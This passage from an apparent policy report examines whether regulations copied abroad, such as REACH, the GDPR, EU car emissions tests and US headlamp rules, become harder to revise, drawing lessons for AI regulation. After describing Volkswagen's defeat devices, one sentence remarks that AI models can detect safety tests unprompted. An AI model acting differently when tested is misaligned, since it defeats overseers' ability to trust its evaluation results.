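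Industry is almost certain to apply to renew widely used exemptions. Compliance & Risks' *RoHS Exemption Roadmap* (2025), in which the consultancy answers clients' questions, says there is "no chance" that industry will let the exemption for lead in copper alloys lapse without applying. These companies have invested in products that contain lead, so they defend the exemption rather than the restriction. Manufacturers that have already paid to remove lead have the opposite interest, because expiry would force their competitors to remove it too.

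### Whether worldwide adoption protected REACH

The abandoned REACH revision is weak evidence of entrenchment because it would have made the law stricter in most respects. *REACH revision abandoned* (2026), by the flame-retardant industry group pinfa, lists the measures the Commission dropped or postponed, including the registration of polymers, new hazard categories such as hormone disruption, and the mixture factor. Companies would have a reason to oppose these new costs even if no country outside Europe had copied REACH.

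The industry also wanted to change the existing law. In 2025, Cefic published a ten-point plan for REACH that asked for fewer administrative requirements and more predictable rules. The EEB, a federation of environmental groups, says in *Too little, too late* that Cefic also wanted more exemptions for highly hazardous chemicals, and that the Commission's draft adopted several of Cefic's ideas. If chemical companies valued REACH mainly as a barrier to competitors, they would have less reason to want it loosened.

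Cefic's plan called for equal enforcement against manufacturers outside the EU, ChemistryViews reported, and that demand does fit the theory. In recent checks across 29 European countries, inspectors found that a third of the substances in imported mixtures lacked the required registration, according to the Council's note. European producers had paid for their registrations and wanted importers to pay as well. But producers who ask regulators to enforce a rule can also want a better one.

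The competitiveness argument is also evidence against entrenchment. The Council's note describes an industry under pressure from high energy costs and from foreign competitors that don't comply with EU requirements. Tighter rules would have put European companies at less of a disadvantage if every major producer in the world had followed REACH and been bound to follow its revision. On this account, the revision failed partly because REACH had not spread far enough.

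Companies may have told officials things in private that they did not say in public. The Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended* (2026) cites a count by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory of 93 meetings between the Commission and industry and 14 with civil society. The count shows unequal access, but not what anyone argued. In the reasons they gave publicly, Roswall, the Council and the trade associations did not mention factories in Asia that had already adapted to REACH, or foreign governments whose own copies of the law would no longer match it after a revision. By 2011, 34 members of the World Trade Organization had raised concerns about REACH, but they were objecting to the original law rather than to a revision.

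### Whether rulemaking is slow anyway

Attributing a delay in changing a rule to its adoption abroad requires knowing how long governments take to change rules that nobody has copied. American legal scholars have debated this since the early 1990s. In *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process*, McGarity (1992) argued that courts, Congress and the White House had imposed so many procedures and reviews on federal agencies that rulemaking had become slow and rigid, a problem he called ossification. He also worried that agencies were avoiding the process by making policy in less open ways.

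Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, checked this against the rules that the US Department of the Interior proposed for public comment between 1950 and 1990. They compared the rules from before 1976 with those from the later, supposedly ossified years.

| Measure | Up to 1975 | 1976 to 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals that became final rules | 89% | 88% |
| Finished within about 200 days of proposal | 80% | 40% |
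| Finished within one year | 90% | 65% |
| Time for 90% to be finished | About one year | About two years |

The share of finished rules leaves out proposals that the department abandoned. Rulemaking slowed, but the department also produced over 50% more rules a year, and only 17 rules in the whole period, fewer than 1%, took five years or longer. Some of the extra time may have been worthwhile. The average proposal from the National Park Service, one of the department's agencies, grew from about 1,200 words to 3,200, and the agency began to answer public comments in detail. *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (Yackee and Yackee, 2010), an earlier study of all federal agencies from 1983 to 2006, found that procedural requirements might speed rules up at first.

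Richard Pierce, a scholar of administrative law, disagrees with Yackee and Yackee's standard for what counts as slow. In the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, he points out that agencies rarely meet the deadlines Congress sets, and that many specialists in particular agencies regard the delays as serious. An agency can finish most rules within two years and still be late with the most important ones. Yackee and Yackee acknowledge that officials may avoid proposing controversial rules, which their data can't show.

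Yackee and Yackee's method would record no delay for REACH, because it measures the time from a published proposal to a final rule, and the Commission never published a proposal to revise REACH. The EU's labelling changes took about 16 months from proposal to ministers' approval, which would look normal by the standards of the Interior Department, even though they needed the agreement of national governments rather than one agency. Most of the difference between the two EU measures arose before publication, when officials were still deciding whether to propose anything. A study of entrenchment would therefore have to measure delay from the first official finding that a rule needs changing.

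## Copied laws and recognition between governments in data protection

A government that has copied a foreign law must amend its own statute to keep up when the original changes. If the country that wrote the original gives easier market access to countries with matching rules, a government that drops a useless requirement on its own may lose that access, which gives it a reason to keep the requirement.

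Both effects should show up in data protection. Dozens of countries have followed the EU through two generations of law, and the EU is now trying to amend the second.

### Two generations of law

The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive set common rules for handling personal data, meaning information about identifiable people. It also put pressure on countries outside Europe, because the EU threatened to prohibit transfers of personal data to any country whose protection the European Commission did not find "adequate" (*None of Your Business*, Brookings, 1998). Schwartz's *The EU-U.S. Privacy Collision* (2013) credits the directive with shaping many laws inside and outside the EU.

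In January 2012, the European Commission proposed a replacement for the 1995 Data Protection Directive. The EU adopted it as the GDPR in April 2016, even though many foreign laws already resembled the directive by then. The GDPR has applied since May 2018.

Graham Greenleaf, an Australian law professor, has published a count of national data privacy laws every two years since 2011. His 2019 article in Privacy Laws & Business and its follow-ups give these totals.

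| Date | Countries with a data privacy law |
|---|---|
| End of 2009 | About 82 |
| Early 2015 | 109 |
| Early 2019 | 132 |
| Early 2021 | 145 |
| March 2022 | 157 |
| March 2025 | 172 |

Since Sweden passed the first national data privacy law in 1973, an average of 3.3 countries a year have adopted one, and 5.4 a year since 2020 (Greenleaf, 2025, *172 Countries with Data Privacy Laws*). The GDPR substantially influenced most of the twelve new laws in the year to March 2022 (Greenleaf, 2022, *Now 157 Countries*).

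The totals overstate the number of copies. Greenleaf counts any law that meets minimum formal requirements, whether or not anyone enforces it. Bhutan's law covers only the information technology and media sectors, and Lebanon's created no data protection authority. Of the 132 laws in early 2019, 104 were outside the EU, and only some of those followed the GDPR closely, including Brazil's 2018 law and Benin's 2017 digital code. Greenleaf considered Benin's code the most GDPR-like legislation outside the EU.

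### How long the copies took to catch up

Several countries with data protection laws from the directive's era had to decide what to do when the GDPR replaced the directive. Most of the dates below come from Greenleaf's 2019 article, and Albania's come from CEPA's map of the GDPR's spread.

| Country | Earlier law | Update | Time since the EU adopted the GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benin | 2009 | June 2017 | 1 year 2 months |
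| Mauritius | 2004 | December 2017 | 1 year 8 months |
| Uruguay | Already recognised as adequate | 2018 | Roughly 2 years |
| Argentina, Israel, New Zealand | Already recognised as adequate | Still only bills in February 2019 | At least 2 years 9 months |
| Albania | 2008 | December 2024 | 8 years 8 months |

Some EU members were late too. Nine months after the GDPR began to apply, five of the 28 had not yet passed the national laws that must accompany it.

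*Global data privacy laws 2021* (Greenleaf, 2021) reports that at least 13 countries updated or replaced their laws in 2019 and 2020, and another 11 introduced bills to do so. At that rate, each of the 104 non-EU laws would be updated about once every sixteen years on average. The EU took 21 years to replace its own directive, so the countries that followed it don't look unusually slow. *Global data privacy laws 2025* (Greenleaf, 2025) concludes that revisions of existing laws have become more important than new laws, so updates may also have sped up.

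However, almost all of this evidence concerns rules becoming stricter. In 2019 Greenleaf wrote that countries updating their laws had "invariably" strengthened them. Countries that copied EU law can evidently catch up when the EU adds duties, but the EU has not yet removed a major duty from the GDPR, so nobody knows how quickly other countries would follow if it did.

### What adequacy decisions discourage

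An adequacy decision is a finding by the European Commission that a foreign country protects personal data well enough for data to flow there freely. The Commission considers the country's privacy law, its respect for human rights, the independence of its regulator and the government's access to data. The country's protection must be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, but the EU's Court of Justice does not require a point-by-point copy. Without a decision, European companies can still send data there, but they need other legal arrangements, such as standard contract clauses, which take time and money.

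Schwartz (2019) found that the EU had applied the adequacy test flexibly, negotiating with individual countries and accepting different ways to meet it. Canada amended its law to require companies to report data breaches but otherwise did little to close the gap with the GDPR, according to Greenleaf. It still had adequacy status in 2024.

Adequacy can also speed up a revision. Uruguay had to strengthen its law to keep its adequacy status. The prospect of losing access gives followers a reason to update requirements that have become too weak, but not to drop ones that have become useless, because the EU doesn't penalise a country for being too strict.

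#### The United Kingdom after Brexit

The UK left the EU with the GDPR in its own law, and in 2021 the European Commission granted it a four-year adequacy decision. In 2022 the UK minister responsible for data protection, Michelle Donelan, promised to replace the GDPR with a British system "whilst retaining our data adequacy", according to Computing's *Government has made it pretty clear it just wants a free pass*.

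The government's estimates show how those two aims conflict. Suppose a change to the law is worth *b*, losing adequacy would cost *L*, and the change raises the risk of losing it by *q*. The change is worthwhile only if *b* > *q* × *L*. In its *Written Evidence (DAT0013)* to a House of Lords committee, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology valued continued adequacy at about £2 billion over ten years and estimated the yearly gains from the reform bill then before Parliament. Discounting those gains at 3.5% a year gives a rough break-even value for *q*.

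| Change | Yearly gain | Value over ten years | Extra risk that would cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bill's savings for business | £129 million | £1.08 billion | 54% |
| Its changes for AI and machine learning | £8 million | £68 million | 3.4% |

The percentages are only approximate, because the estimates mix cost savings with extra output and may use different price years, but the contrast is large. A government might accept a sizeable risk for a whole package of reforms, but a single small improvement isn't worth even a 5% risk. Adequacy therefore discourages a country from fixing outdated requirements one at a time, unless the Commission indicates beforehand that it won't object. British officials held technical discussions with the Commission about their plans from 2021 onwards.

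The UK government's *British Businesses to Save Billions Under New UK Version of GDPR* had promised larger gains, of more than £4 billion over ten years. By that estimate, the reforms would have been worth more than adequacy, but ministers never proposed giving up adequacy.

A different government passed the Data (Use and Access) Act in 2025. In *Opinion 26/2025 regarding the European Commission Draft Implementing Decision* (2025), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, observed that the UK had intended to diverge from EU law but had enacted only "limited changes". The Commission extended the old decision by six months to assess the new Act, then renewed adequacy until December 27, 2031, as it announced in *Commission renews decisions to allow for the free and safe flow* (2025).

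Fear of losing adequacy probably contributed to this outcome. In October 2024 the House of Lords European Affairs Committee's *British businesses and NHS face huge extra costs* warned of "significant" extra costs for businesses and the health service. But four prime ministers held office between the first consultation in 2021 and the Act, which would have slowed any reform. The gains from reform may also have been smaller than ministers hoped. Computer Weekly's *UK presses on with post Brexit data protection reform* quotes a critic, Monahan, who expected many British firms to keep to EU standards so they could keep trading in the EU. Relaxing British law would have changed little for those firms.

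The UK also changed its rules. The EDPB noted that ministers had gained powers to change the rules on automated decisions and on transfers of data abroad with less parliamentary scrutiny, and that the new UK test for sending data to other countries was less complete. The campaign group Open Rights Group (2026) argued that the Commission "severely underestimates" how far British protection has declined. If that is right, the renewal of the UK's adequacy status shows that adequacy constrains followers less than its legal test implies.

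Adequacy mostly restrains countries that want to change their rules before the EU does. Once the EU relaxes a requirement, countries that follow it can relax theirs with little risk to their adequacy status, because the Commission compares their laws with current EU law. Because of this restraint, fewer countries try an alternative first, and EU legislators have fewer results to learn from.

### Cookie banners

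Cookies are small files that a website stores on a visitor's device, for instance to remember a shopping basket or track the visitor across sites. The duty to ask permission comes from the ePrivacy Directive of 2002, not the GDPR. A 2009 amendment to the directive requires sites to get consent for any cookie that isn't strictly necessary for the service the visitor wants. The GDPR then tightened the definition of consent, so sites could no longer treat silence as agreement.

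Few people defend the resulting banners. The Commission itself has acknowledged "consent fatigue and the proliferation of cookie banners", according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. Visitors who dismiss many banners a day are unlikely to weigh each choice, and a browser setting could let them choose once.

Providing consent banners quickly became an industry. By February 2019, less than a year after the online advertising association IAB Europe launched a shared system for recording consent, 176 companies had registered to provide banners and 472 advertising firms had joined, its policy director told Privacy Laws & Business. Those figures don't measure how many sites outside Europe show banners to visitors outside Europe, and there is little direct evidence on that. A website can limit the banner to Europeans as easily as it can a chatbot notice. If it shows one in Chicago or São Paulo, the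 owner may have chosen a single version for the whole world or may be responding to a local privacy law. The cookie rule is therefore weak evidence on whether companies converge on one version worldwide, and is more useful for studying how the EU revises an unpopular rule.

#### The failed regulation

In 2017 the Commission proposed an ePrivacy Regulation to replace the directive. National governments took four years to agree on a negotiating position and never reached a deal with the European Parliament. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

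The European Commission tried again on November 19, 2025, with the Digital Omnibus, a package of proposed amendments to several digital laws. People could set their tracking preferences once, for example in the browser, and websites would have to respect them. If someone refused tracking, a site could not ask again for at least six months.

National governments removed the proposed cookie signal from their draft in June 2026, after lobbying in which Google played a central role, according to PPC Land's *EU Council drops cookie signal after Google lobbying* (2026). Dachwitz (2026), in *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten*, called it the only proposal in the package meant to make life easier for users as well as companies. Some companies preferred the familiar rule to its replacement, much as chemical producers had asked for stability after paying to comply with REACH. Advertisers,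 however, were probably worried mainly that more people would refuse tracking.

#### Where the changes stand

The Council, which represents the national governments, announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that it had agreed its position on October 21, 2026. The position would keep the consent rule but add exemptions. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) lists exemptions for cookies that a site needs to provide its service, measure its audience or keep the user's device secure. A site would have to wait four months after a visitor answered a banner before asking again. Germany wanted three months. It voted against the position, as did Austria and Estonia.

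Some banners would disappear under the Council's version, but most sites that track visitors for advertising would still have to ask for consent. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations between the institutions can begin only after that. As of December 2026, the old rule still applies.

### Foreign copies or European politics

The Omnibus would also amend the GDPR. The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data so that information that could identify someone would not always count. That could free many companies from the GDPR when they handle data with the names removed. The EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, objected in February 2026. Wiewiórowski warned that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data", as White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating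 stance*.

National governments sided with the regulators. In comments published in the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026), France and Poland welcomed the decision to keep the existing definition. Campaigners at EDRi also welcomed it in *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), but still wanted the EU to reject the whole package. Members of the European Parliament then proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a site that scores each one for its effect on privacy. Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the camps in Parliament were still far apart in October.

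These objections concern Europeans' rights, legal certainty and the European economy. Germany and France opposed the browser setting because they feared it would hurt European businesses, and Germany wanted a study of its effects first. Neither the regulators nor the governments cited similar laws in Brazil or Benin as a reason to leave the GDPR unchanged.

Foreign copies of the GDPR could in principle give European legislators a reason to keep an outdated rule. Brazil and Benin adopted both the GDPR's duties and its restriction on sending data to countries with inadequate protection. If the EU weakened the GDPR far enough, Brazil could decide that Europe no longer protected data adequately. If the record of the Omnibus negotiations showed that legislators worried about this, it would be strong evidence of entrenchment.

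The timing offers slightly more support for entrenchment. The Commission proposed changes to the AI Act on the same day as the data protection changes, and the institutions reached a provisional deal on the AI changes by May 7, 2026, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). The GDPR has many more foreign imitations than the AI Act, so the theory predicts that its revision would be slower, as it has been. But the AI changes mainly had to postpone imminent deadlines, which gave legislators a reason to hurry. The data protection changes had no such deadline and touch a fundamental right. The EU's national leaders asked for agreement on every pending simplification package before the end of 2026, according to a progress note by the Council of the EU (2026), but the data protection part will miss that date.

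European politics therefore explains most of the delay in reforming cookie consent and the GDPR. Other countries' copying of EU law matters more after a reform, when they decide whether to adopt the EU's changes.

New wording may not change practice quickly, even in Europe. Truth on the Market argues that the package's greatest weakness is that it does not address enforcement, because the regulators who turned the GDPR into a "law of everything" would interpret new exemptions just as narrowly.

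### When companies treat Europeans separately

Companies sometimes act before governments update their laws. In April 2018, a month before the GDPR applied, Facebook decided to move about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from its Irish terms of service to its American ones. That took those users outside the GDPR's direct reach, although Facebook said it would offer the same privacy protections everywhere. With little effort, the change separated Facebook's legal liability for these users from its liability under the GDPR, and it left the company free to adopt different privacy practices for them later.

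AI developers have gone further and released some models late or not at all in Europe, which GovAI attributes mainly to data protection law. The Omnibus would remove part of that reason. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains that a new article in the Council's draft would let companies process personal data to develop and run AI systems on the ground of "legitimate interest", without asking for consent. Many developers already rely on that ground, but its legality was disputed. People would keep the right to object. If the article becomes law, developers will have a clearer legal basis for training on Europeans' data, while countries that copied the GDPR in 2017 or 2018 will still have the older, uncertain text. Training on data from some of those countries could then be more legally doubtful than training on data from the EU.

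## Test procedures and strict standards in the car industry

The EU has not yet removed a major duty from the GDPR, but it has replaced an outdated car test that China, India and other countries had copied. The dates when those countries made the same change show how long a copied requirement can stay in force after the original is replaced.

### The European driving cycle

To measure a car's emissions, a laboratory runs it on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds and analyses the exhaust. Until 2017 Europe used the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC). It lasted about 20 minutes, with gentle acceleration and an average speed of about 34 km/h. According to the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT, 2016), a research group, engineers developed the cycle in the 1980s and did not originally intend it to measure fuel consumption. The EU nevertheless used it in 2009 for its first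 limits on the average carbon dioxide (CO₂) emissions of each manufacturer's new cars.

A manufacturer could now meet its limit by improving its test results, whether or not its cars burned less fuel on the road. *From Laboratory to Road* (2014), a report in the ICCT's series, found that manufacturers appeared to be taking advantage of flexibilities in the test procedure. They could, for example, start the test with a fully charged battery, so that the engine did not have to charge it.

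The newest report in the series, *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026), puts the real emissions of new cars 4% above the official figures in 2001 and about 37% above them in 2016. An earlier edition put the gap at 42%, according to carsales' *Test v real-world fuel consumption gap widens*, so the exact peak is uncertain, but the gap clearly grew.

A gap of that size can hide a complete lack of progress. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a manufacturer's official average falls from 150 grams of CO₂ per kilometre in 2001 to 120 grams in 2016, a cut of 20%. With the gaps that Díaz and colleagues report, its cars' real emissions rise by 5%, from 156 grams (150 × 1.04) to 164 grams (120 × 1.37), an increase that the test has become too weak to detect.

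Volkswagen went further and illegally programmed diesel cars to detect when they were being tested for other pollutants. AI models can now detect safety tests without anyone programming them to.

Other countries' tests also became less realistic. ICCT (2017) compared official and real-world figures for more than 1.5 million cars in the EU, the United States, China and Japan, and found that the gap had grown in all four markets. It grew fastest in the EU between 2001 and 2014.

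### How long the copies lasted

China and India based their exhaust pollutant limits on Europe's, known as Euro 1 to Euro 6, and adopted Europe's test methods too. China also used the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC) for its fuel consumption standards from 2004, according to DieselNet's *China*. India used a variant with a lower top speed, the Modified Indian Driving Cycle. Australian buyers also saw NEDC figures when they compared cars.

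In September 2017 the EU began to replace the NEDC with the Worldwide harmonized Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), which governments had developed together through the United Nations. The new test lasts 30 minutes and includes higher speeds and sharper acceleration. ICCT's *China's Stage 4 fuel consumption standard for light commercial vehicles* (2024) gives the dates for China, and Autocar Professional's *Government Notifies WLTP Cycle for BS-VI Emission Testing From April 2027* gives the date for India.

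| Rules | Switch to the new test | Time after the EU's first switch |
|---|---|---|
| EU, new models | September 2017 | – |
| EU, all new cars | September 2018 | 1 year |
| China, exhaust pollutants | 2020 | About 3 years |
| China, fuel use of cars | 2021 | About 4 years |
| China, fuel use of light commercial vehicles, new designs | January 2026 | 8 years 4 months |
| China, fuel use of light commercial vehicles, all new vehicles | February 2028 | 10 years 5 months |
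| India, exhaust pollutants | April 2027 | 9 years 7 months |

So an outdated European test did spread, and parts of it will have stayed in use elsewhere for about a decade after Europe dropped it. Manufacturers selling in both Europe and India have had to test separately for each market, because neither accepts results from the other's test cycle. This resembles the vaccine makers' double testing.

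China adopted the new test one type of rule at a time, as it brought in each rule's next stage, so the rules for light commercial vehicles didn't use it until their fourth stage. When a country revises its rules on a schedule, the schedule largely determines how long it keeps an outdated copy.

#### Why a test is hard to replace

Changing a test means changing every limit based on it. China had set a target of 4.0 litres per 100 km for the average new car in 2025, measured on the NEDC. This became 4.6 litres on the new cycle, according to *中国机动车油耗标准最新进展* (柳, 2021), a presentation on China's fuel standards. Without the conversion, the new test would have made the target about 13% stricter.

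Companies also choose technologies that do well on the existing test. Hao and Liu (2021) point out that China's switch affected both the target and how effective different fuel-saving technologies were. For example, a system that turns the engine off at red lights earns more credit on the NEDC because the car spends more of that test standing still. A manufacturer that has invested in such systems loses part of their official benefit when the test changes, so it has a reason to resist the change even if it doesn't object to stricter limits.

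India has taken a simpler approach to exhaust pollutants by changing the test but keeping its existing limits. This avoids an argument about how to convert the limits, but they may be harder to meet under the new test.

The NEDC's spread may have slowed its replacement in Europe, because developing a test through the United Nations requires agreement among countries and could take longer than writing a purely European one. But the UN process also gave China and India a finished replacement to adopt. Regardless of the NEDC's spread, the EU had a large obstacle at home because its own CO₂ limits were written in NEDC terms.

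### The new test is ageing too

The WLTP is more realistic than the NEDC, but its results have also started to drift from real-world emissions. Since 2021, new combustion and hybrid cars in the EU have carried meters that record the fuel they use on the road. Díaz and colleagues analysed these data for about 8 million cars. For petrol, diesel and ordinary hybrid cars, real emissions were 18% above the official figures in 2021 and 19% above in 2023. Drivers' reports to a German website showed a smaller gap of 11% to 12%, which was also growing.

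Plug-in hybrids, which can run on either a charged battery or fuel, do much worse. In 2023 their real emissions averaged about five times the official figure, mainly because the official calculation assumes that people drive on electricity far more than they do. In simplified form, it is:

*official emissions* = (1 − *u*) × *E*

Here *E* is what the car emits when it runs on fuel, and *u* is the assumed share of electric driving. If *E* is 160 grams per kilometre and *u* is 85%, the official figure is 24 grams. If the owner's actual share of electric driving is 25%, the car emits 120 grams, five times as much. This error comes from the assumed value of *u*, so measuring *E* more accurately in the laboratory would not correct it.

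Regulators can use the meters to find such errors without waiting for outside researchers. EU law requires the Commission to use them to check that official values stay representative, according to the European Environment Agency. By the end of 2026, the Commission must also assess whether it could adjust each manufacturer's results from 2030 to stop the gap from growing. The EU corrected the plug-in formula in 2025 and plans another correction for 2027.

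Legislators can still stop such corrections. electrive's *ICCT study finds high CO₂ emissions from modern plug-in hybrids* (2026) reports that a preliminary draft in the European Parliament would suspend future corrections. A rule that updates automatically from data can therefore become outdated if the companies it affects persuade politicians to stop the updates.

### American headlamps, a slow rule that Europe and Asia did not copy

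American headlamp rules show how slowly a government can revise a rule, even when most of the world has adopted a different one. They were long written for cars with two beams, a low one that does not dazzle other drivers and a high one for empty roads. An adaptive beam combines the two by using a camera to detect other vehicles and dimming only the part of the beam that would reach their drivers' eyes.

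Europe first allowed adaptive beams in 2006. The United States did so in February 2022, when the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, issued *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Lamps, Reflective Devices, and Associated Equipment*. Drivers in Europe and Asia had been using the technology for years by then, so the delay can't have come from those markets copying the American rule.

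| Period | Length | Main reason for the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Europe's permission in 2006 to Toyota's petition in March 2013 | About 7 years | Manufacturers were unsure whether the American rule allowed adaptive beams |
| Petition to NHTSA's proposal in October 2018 | 5 years 7 months | NHTSA studied glare and drafted a test |
| Proposal to final rule in February 2022 | 3 years 4 months | Comments from industry and further testing |
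| Final rule to sales by several manufacturers in 2026 | About 4½ years | Manufacturers had to make their systems pass |

In the first of these periods, nobody had formally asked for a change, and NHTSA had not formally said whether adaptive beams were legal. In its 2018 proposal, NHTSA tentatively concluded that they would violate at least some of the existing requirements. Volkswagen and BMW had meanwhile asked for temporary exemptions, but NHTSA denied both requests on the day it published the final rule, so neither company got early relief (*Notice of denial of petitions for a temporary exemption*).

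#### Why the agency did not copy Europe's test

In Europe, an official engineer drives a new model on public roads and judges whether its lights dazzle anyone. American manufacturers certify their own cars, and US law requires standards to be "stated in objective terms", so NHTSA considered the European test unsuitable.

SAE, a US-based engineering association, published an alternative in 2016. Its test uses sensors on a track to measure how much light would reach other drivers. For example, an oncoming driver 120 metres away may receive no more than 0.3 lux, with a small allowance for systems that do nearly as well as an ordinary low beam. Manufacturers wanted NHTSA to stay close to this test, because separate American requirements would mean making parts specially for the American market. NHTSA moved towards their position but insisted on testing cars on real curves, since SAE's test track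 was straight.

The public also had reasons to want caution. When NHTSA asked about headlamp glare in 2001, it received more than 5,000 comments. Brighter lamps that failed to detect an oncoming car would have made glare worse. Some of the delay was therefore spent making the new technology safer, but the seven years of uncertainty about the old rule did not contribute to that.

In November 2021, Congress ordered NHTSA to allow adaptive beams within two years. The agency already had a proposal and published its rule three months later.

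#### What manufacturers did while they waited

Manufacturers did not apply the restrictive American rule to the rest of the world, so it delayed adaptive headlights only for Americans. Some manufacturers fitted cars sold in America with headlamps whose lights could be controlled separately, but kept adaptive beams switched off while the cars were moving and used the lights mainly for welcome animations, according to TechSpot's *US drivers are finally getting the adaptive headlights* (2026). They made the cars different for each market at a late stage, as Tesla did with its software limits on Autopilot in Europe.

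Tesla has since turned on adaptive beams in several existing models with a software update, but Porsche has not yet done so. Carlos Montes, who manages lighting systems at the electric carmaker Rivian, says the American test is clearer than the one he worked with in Europe but much harder to engineer for. A rule that permits a new technology under demanding conditions can therefore take years to have much effect.

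NHTSA considered it not feasible to quantify the rule's benefits, so it did not estimate how many lives earlier approval might have saved. Half of American traffic deaths happen at night, when only about a quarter of driving takes place, but alcohol and fatigue also contribute to those crashes.

#### The comparison with the European test

The EU took eight years, from 2009 to 2017, to replace a test that other countries had copied. The US took sixteen years, from 2006 to 2022, to change a headlamp rule that Europe and Asia had not copied. Under the third premise, the copied test should have taken longer to change. However, the two governments have different legal duties, and the result depends on the start date chosen. If the US rule became outdated only when Toyota asked for a change, the delay was about nine years, close to the EU's eight.

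The United States allowed adaptive headlamp beams sixteen years after Europe, even though no copies of the US rule in Europe or Asia were holding it back. A similar delay in revising a widely copied AI rule would therefore not by itself show that copying had caused the delay.

Adoption abroad may now speed up the next American revision, because a common standard elsewhere gives a country that differs from it a reason to catch up. In October 2026, NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Moves to Modernize Outdated Vehicle Lighting Standards* announced that the agency would rewrite its lighting rules with help from manufacturers, safety groups and engineers. One aim of the rewrite is to bring the rules closer to international standards.

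### When the strict standard weakens

California has more power over cars than any other state, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must grant a waiver before California can enforce a new emission standard. Other states may then adopt the same standard, but they may not write standards of their own.

States that copy a California standard can enforce it only while California holds its waiver. If California loses the waiver, manufacturers don't have to wait for each state to repeal its own law. A vaccine maker can't drop an old test everywhere this way, because each country's requirement is legally independent of the others.

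In June 2025 Congress and President Trump cancelled three waivers. One covered a California rule that would have required all new cars sold in the state to be electric, hydrogen-powered or plug-in hybrid by 2035. California challenged the decision in court.

The EPA then targeted older standards. In June 2026 it reclassified four more waivers as "rules", according to *Attorney General Bonta Secures Preliminary Injunction* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). The label matters because the Congressional Review Act generally lets Congress cancel an agency's rules but not its orders. On September 2, Judge Beryl Howell temporarily blocked the change after finding that California was likely to win (Mindock, *A federal judge just suggested that EPA's Zeldin may have misled Congress*, 2026).

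Federal standards weakened as well. Later that month Trump announced that he had approved new fuel economy rules, according to Stimson (2026) in *Trump says he approved new fuel economy standards*. The rules lower the requirement from 50.4 to 34.9 miles per gallon, a cut of 31%. *GM Could Be The Biggest Winner Of US Emissions Rules Rollback* (O'Neill, 2026) puts the expected saving for General Motors (GM) at $20.4 billion through 2031. GM could hardly save that much if it planned to keep building to the old standard.

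#### How fast manufacturers changed their plans

Manufacturers had begun to change their plans long before the final rule. *Detroit Big 3 Delay Major Models* (Anderson, 2025) reported that by February 2025, a month after Trump took office and four months before Congress cancelled the waivers, Detroit's three big carmakers were delaying major models and shifting their attention from electric cars to hybrids and petrol cars.

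Dnistran's *All The EVs That Got Canceled Or Delayed In 2025 And 2026* is a running list of the cancellations that followed in the American market. GM discontinued its electric delivery vans in October 2025 and said demand had developed much more slowly than it expected. In December 2025, Ford stopped making the electric F-150 Lightning pickup after three and a half years on sale, and cancelled its planned successor, to focus on hybrids and electric vehicles with a petrol generator. Honda's Acura brand dropped its electric RSX a few months before the launch.

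Even large investments did not keep companies committed to electric cars. GM and the South Korean battery maker LG Energy Solution had built a $2.3 billion battery plant in Ohio. In autumn 2025 they announced that it would stop work in January, and the joint venture laid off about 480 workers indefinitely, according to *How Trump's war on EVs derailed America's auto-factory revival* (Hall, Eckert and Kirkham, 2026). In the chemicals example, past spending gave a company a reason to defend the rule, but a battery plant earns money only if people keep buying electric cars.

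#### Other causes, and what companies may have kept

The repeal of the regulations was only one of several causes of the cancellations. The announcement about the battery plant came a few weeks after a $7,500 federal tax credit for electric cars ended and sales dropped. Dnistran blames weak demand, the lost credits and the lost regulations, and mentions import tariffs for one Dodge model. The cancellations show that manufacturers did not feel bound by the earlier plans once conditions changed, but not how much of the change repeal alone would have caused.

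Some manufacturers also treated the American market separately. BMW is withdrawing its electric iX from the United States after five years but will sell it elsewhere until 2027. Volkswagen's Audi brand will stop selling its cheapest electric model in the United States after the 2026 version. Neither company needed to change its electric plans for Europe to drop these models in the United States.

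Companies that cancel electric models may still follow other parts of California's standards. An electric sales quota costs a manufacturer money on every car it struggles to sell, but an engine that already meets a strict pollutant limit may cost more to redesign than to keep. A list of cancelled electric models doesn't show whether manufacturers are keeping those engines.

In 2019, while the first Trump administration was weakening federal emissions standards, Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen also agreed with California to keep reducing their cars' emissions nationwide. They knew that a later president could restore the standards, and that cars in development would still be on sale when that happened. The same foresight can lead companies to stop following a strict rule if they don't expect it to return.

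### Car models and AI models

The car cases suggest that companies respond more quickly to a change in a target than to a change in a test. They can plan for a weaker target as soon as they expect it. A new test requires officials to convert old limits, and it makes past results hard to compare with new ones. For AI, raising a compute threshold would be like changing a target. Replacing a widely used test for dangerous capabilities would be more like the switch from the NEDC, because a developer that has defined an unacceptable risk as a score on the old test would need to work out the equivalent score on the new one.

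Cars also stay on sale much longer than AI models stay at the frontier, which is why regulators often give existing designs extra time. The EU gave them one more year before they had to be tested under the WLTP, and China is giving light commercial vehicles about two. If a carmaker redesigns each model every six years and spaces the redesigns evenly, half of its range will still have the old design three years after a rule changes.

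The four AI developers in GovAI's study each made about twelve releases a year. A developer that releases models this often can stop following a useless requirement in new releases within weeks of its repeal, and it has little money tied up in any one model that complied with the old rule. It therefore has less reason than a carmaker or a chemical producer to defend the rule.

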